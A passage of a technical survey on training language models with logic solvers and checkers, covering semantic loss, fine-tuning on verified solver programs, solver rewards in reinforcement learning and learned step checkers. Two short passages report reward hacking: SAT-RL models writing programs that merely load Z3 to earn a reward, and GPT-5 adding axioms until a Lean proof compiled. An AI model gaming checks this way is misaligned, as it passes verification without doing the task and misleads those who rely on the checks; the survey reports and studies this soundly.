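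| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% → 9.2% | 8.0% → 14.7% |

As with Amazon's system, the checks let fewer errors through because they accept fewer statements. The first collection also includes mistakes from the project in which Mei and Douglas developed the checks, so the result there may overstate how well they work. But some of the flags on statements labeled "correct" were justified. In the graduate collection, the numerical test flagged 41 such statements, and expert review found a real defect in every one, mostly in the original English. The test for emptiness was much less precise, and 10 of its 11 flags on "correct" statements were false alarms.

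A simple related test, which checks whether the conclusion is identical to one of the premises, would have caught DeepSeek-R1's formula about the Tokyo medals. It would not have caught the formula about the design that Max adores, which is neither empty nor contradictory. A program also can't determine by sampling points whether "by Max" means that Max made something.

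## Training models on the checker's verdicts

In 2021, Nye and colleagues suggested that a neural network could learn from their rule-based checker. Each sentence the checker rejects is an example of a contradiction, and each one it accepts is an example of a consistent continuation, so nobody has to label them by hand. They compared this to the way people turn slow, deliberate reasoning into a fast habit. They had a neural checker in mind, but most later work uses the verdicts to train the generator itself, in one of three ways:

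1. A training loss penalizes the model for giving probability to answers that break a rule.
2. The checker filters a model's outputs, and fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate those that passed.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that score well with the checker more likely.

### A loss that measures rule-breaking

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defined one that depends only on how likely a network's answers are to obey a rule α:

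$$L(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{z\,\models\,\alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,z_i\text{ true}}p_i\prod_{i:\,z_i\text{ false}}(1-p_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to statement i being true, and z runs over the combinations of true and false that obey the rule. The formula treats the answers as independent.

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) applied this loss to language models. One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. A model might give "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.3.

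| Flower | Mortal | Obeys the rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | 0.27 |
| true | false | no | 0.63 |
| false | true | yes | 0.03 |
| false | false | yes | 0.07 |

The three permitted rows add up to 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. Training can reduce it by making the model more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. BeliefBank's solver could likewise resolve a conflict between two answers by changing either one. If the training data include the fact that a daffodil is a flower, Calanzone and colleagues count only the first row. The loss is then −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training reduces it by raising both probabilities.

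The number of rows in a rule's truth table doubles with every statement, so the researchers first compile each rule into a compact network of sums and products. On BeliefBank's rules, compiling a rule and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds.

### Whether consistency carried over to unseen facts

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw, the question-answering model from the BeliefBank experiments, on facts about 7 animals and plants. They then tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 animals and plants. The last column of the table shows how often the model accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the condition.

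| Training facts | Method | F1 | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Macaw alone | 81% | 83% |
| none | ConCoRD's solver at run time | 91% | 91% |
| only those in rules' conditions | ordinary fine-tuning | 3% | 72% |
| only those in rules' conditions | rule loss | 96% | 99% |
| 10% of all facts | ordinary fine-tuning | 91% | 90% |
| 10% of all facts | rule loss | 89% | 93% |
| 75% of all facts | ordinary fine-tuning | 97% | 98% |
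| 75% of all facts | rule loss | 95% | 98% |

Consistency carried over to new animals and plants, and the trained model beat the external solver. But the test used the same general rules as the training, and the researchers suspect the similarity between the two sets of facts helped.

The gap between 3% and 96% makes the benefit look larger than it is. About 90% of the facts are false, and ordinary fine-tuning on the narrow set taught the model to answer "false" to almost everything. When the training set was a varied 10% of the facts, ordinary fine-tuning scored about as well on F1 as training with the rules, so the rules mainly make up for missing data.

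Training a model on one rule can also make it worse at following another. Training Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on implications alone raised its F1 from 27% to 98%, but the model then gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 1% of the time, down from 34%. Adding a rule about negation to the loss raised this share to 82%, with an F1 of 75%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) rising from 52 to 62.

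In another test, the model learned properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and cars, and then answered questions about 432 subcategories. Its F1 rose from 21% to 72%, but its consistency on contrapositives fell from 84% to 59%.

The loss does little for networks that already obey the rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applied it to 18 prediction tasks, using rules that language models had written. When those rules matched the correct ones, the average F1 changed by at most 0.02. The gain was 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, where the network's unaided answers agreed with the rules only 11% of the time.

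### Fine-tuning on programs that passed

A model that imitates checked outputs can learn how to use a solver as well as what to answer. Training on VeriCoT's verified chains raised a small model's accuracy by only a few points. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains for small models that write programs for Z3, read its output and revise their work over several turns.

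A teacher model first attempted each training problem several times, with access to Z3 but not to the correct answer. The researchers then sorted its attempts:

- Gold attempts reached the right answer and included a program that ran, returned a verdict, was not trivial and used the content of the problem.
- Silver attempts reached the right answer with weak formal support.
- Rejected attempts failed in some other way.

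Three Qwen models learned to imitate the gold attempts. A second stage trained them to prefer a gold attempt to a silver or rejected one on the same problem. The table compares each model before and after both stages on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem.

| Model | Attempts that were right | Problems with all four right | Z3 calls ending in an error | Z3 calls returning "unsat" |
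|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% | 41.3% → 19.0% | 12.3% → 35.3% |
| 9B | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% | 26.0% → 14.4% | 22.7% → 40.0% |
| 27B | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% | 16.9% → 5.5% | 25.0% → 49.1% |

The untrained models also had Z3, so the gains come from using it better. The last column matters because a proof of entailment ends in "unsat". The 4B model also made fewer calls per problem, 2.5 instead of 4.1. The 27B model's answers had almost no room to improve, but its programs still became much cleaner.

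On 180 held-out problems from six benchmarks, the 4B model got 86.9% right in a single attempt, up from 65.7% before training. The untrained model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 91.1% of these problems, but someone would still have to identify the correct one.

The researchers also varied the training data and tested the 4B model on five hard benchmarks. After fine-tuning on the full gold attempts, the model got all four attempts right on 40.9% of the problems. After fine-tuning on the final answers alone, it did so on 12.6%, so including the solver work in the examples made a large difference. Dropping the tests for trivial programs and for programs that ignore the problem barely changed the score (40.3%). Most of the benefit therefore came from selecting attempts that had right answers and programs that ran.

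### The solver as a source of reward

Fine-tuning on gold attempts can only use solutions that the teacher finds, while reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen models on 1,260 synthetic problems paired with correct solver programs. One problem of this type is to count the ways to pack 50 widgets into boxes of four and six. The program contains the equation 4x + 6y = 50, with x and y as non-negative whole numbers, and the solver finds four solutions.

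The models then practiced on 1,575 yes-or-no puzzles from SAT-Bench. The makers of this benchmark generate a formula first and have a language model turn it into a story, so the correct formalization is known. Each attempt earns the sum of four rewards:

| What the solver or grader checks | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer is in a readable format | 0.1 |
| The answer is right | 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", slightly below −1 if wrong |
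| The last program runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
| Z3 finds the model's formula equivalent to the correct one | 1 |

A random guess earns slightly less than zero on average for correctness, so a model that can't solve a puzzle does better to report that than to guess. The table gives accuracy on 525 new SAT-Bench puzzles and on Enigmata, a collection of 36 other kinds of puzzle that the models had not trained on.

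| Model | SAT-Bench | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 14.1% | 33.9% |
| Same model, simpler reinforcement learning | 83.5% | 47.9% |
| Same model, SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% |

The 14.1% is misleadingly low, because a program could read fewer than a fifth of the untrained model's answers. More than 70% of the readable ones must have been right. The second row is a better baseline, because that model also trained on SAT-Bench with tools but got no reward for using a logic solver or writing a correct formula. SAT-RL beat it by 13.7 points on SAT-Bench and by 12 on the new puzzles. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, SAT-RL raised the number of right answers only from 208 to 212 out of 240, so the skill carried over to other puzzles much more than to mathematics.

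Sun and Meel then removed the reward for an equivalent formula. Some of the model's programs now only loaded Z3 and printed a message saying so, which earned the 0.1 reward for a program that runs. The share of equivalent formulas fell from 94.0% to 80.6%, while accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 91.2%, so roughly a tenth of the answers were right without a correct formula behind them.

### Rewards when the right formula is unknown

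Ganguly and colleagues point out that most tasks have no reference formula to reward. A checker can then reward only general signs of quality. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses this approach to train a model that translates technical requirements, such as "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle", into linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. After ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewarded formulas that a program could parse and that were neither contradictory nor true in every case, and penalized formulas that needed repair. The table compares the complete system with and without this reinforcement learning stage. The first and last rows are calculated from the published figures.

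| Share of all outputs | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the checks | 73% | 86% |
| Equivalent to the reference formula | 18% | 28% |
| Pass the checks but are wrong | 55% | 58% |

The reward did not depend on what a requirement meant, yet the share of correct translations rose by half. The share of wrong translations that pass also rose slightly, and about two thirds of the formulas that pass are wrong. The most common mistake is misplacing an operator, such as writing "(p until q) implies r" for "p until (q implies r)". Both formulas are satisfiable and neither is always true, so both pass the checks, whichever one the requirement means.

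A model can also satisfy a checker by changing the problem. GPT-5, for example, tended to add axioms until a Lean proof compiled. The more heavily training rewards passing the check, the more important it is that the check covers what people want.

### Giving credit to individual steps

Rewarding the final answer has a similar weakness, because it also reinforces any invalid or irrelevant steps along the way. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that concludes that Alex has no access because Alex is not a manager, when Alex does have access as an engineer.

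In the PROOF-R1 system, each reasoning step cites the earlier statements it relies on, and a solver tests whether it follows from them. Only a step that passes becomes a fact that later steps may use. A well-formed step gets a reward of 0.1 if it doesn't follow, 0.3 if it follows but cites the wrong rule of inference or makes no progress, and 1 if it passes every check. Only the steps that the final answer depends on get credit for it.

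PROOF-R1 improved accuracy on three benchmarks with four different models. Its problems come with their premises already in logical form, which removes most of the risk of mistranslation. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) also rewards steps that a prover has verified. Both are limited to first-order logic. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend formal checks during generation to mathematical and general reasoning. They report that their models with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat earlier methods by an average of 10.4% and 14.2%, respectively.

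### When a learned checker can improve a weak generator

Many kinds of reasoning have no solver, so the original idea of training a neural checker remains attractive. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove when it can work. Their checker learns from an expert's verdicts on individual steps, and the generator redraws each step until the checker accepts one. The proof needs two conditions:

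- From any correct partial solution it reaches, the generator produces a correct next step with probability at least α.
- The set of possible checkers from which training selects includes one that always agrees with the expert.

A "correct" step here must also make progress, since a series of valid steps could otherwise never solve the problem. The first condition can hold for only some of the problems, and the system may then give up on the rest. The system can also use several generators if at least one meets the condition at each step.

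Suppose α is one half and a solution has 20 steps. The generator alone may finish correctly about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). With a perfect checker and up to 20 draws per step, the generator fails in about 2 cases in 100,000. If α is close to zero, as it was for the walks to the southwest in 2021, checking can't help.

If a learned checker accepts a wrong step, the solution may be wrong, but if it rejects a correct step, the model only has to try again or, at worst, answer "I don't know". Never accepting a wrong step can make learning very slow, though. With 1,024 possible checkers, a majority vote among those not yet ruled out finds a good one after at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can, in the worst case, reject 1,023 correct solutions first.

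The theory also points to a limit of the 2021 suggestion. A perfect checker never rejects a correct step, so a record of its verdicts doesn't show how the generator behaves after such a rejection. If the generator responds to a wrongful rejection with new kinds of error, a checker trained only on that record may accept them. Balcan and colleagues therefore have the checker learn from the steps that follow its own verdicts. The 2021 generator received no feedback, so it could not react in this way, but ConWriter and other systems that explain their objections could have this problem.

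### What the network gains and loses

Training moves much of the computation for checking into a single session. Calanzone and colleagues' model answered the BeliefBank questions in 2,405 seconds, compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD, which uses a solver. They add that a solver makes answers consistent only within a single call, whereas training affects every answer. Sequent-Prover and SAT-RL save less time because their models still call solvers.

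However, a trained model only tends to follow the rules. A solver with correct inputs enforces a hard constraint every time, while the best trained Macaw model broke 1% of the rules it was tested on. Nye and colleagues saw an advantage in explicit rules because mistakes in them are easier to find and correct, and a trained model loses that advantage. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can damage a model's consistency and fluency.

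A model trained on a checker's verdicts can still benefit from having its output checked. In Quansah and Bonnah's system, a repair program revises the model's formulas that fail the checks. Switching it off lowered the share of correct translations from 27.8% to 24.1%, even though the model had trained on the same checks. But only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.
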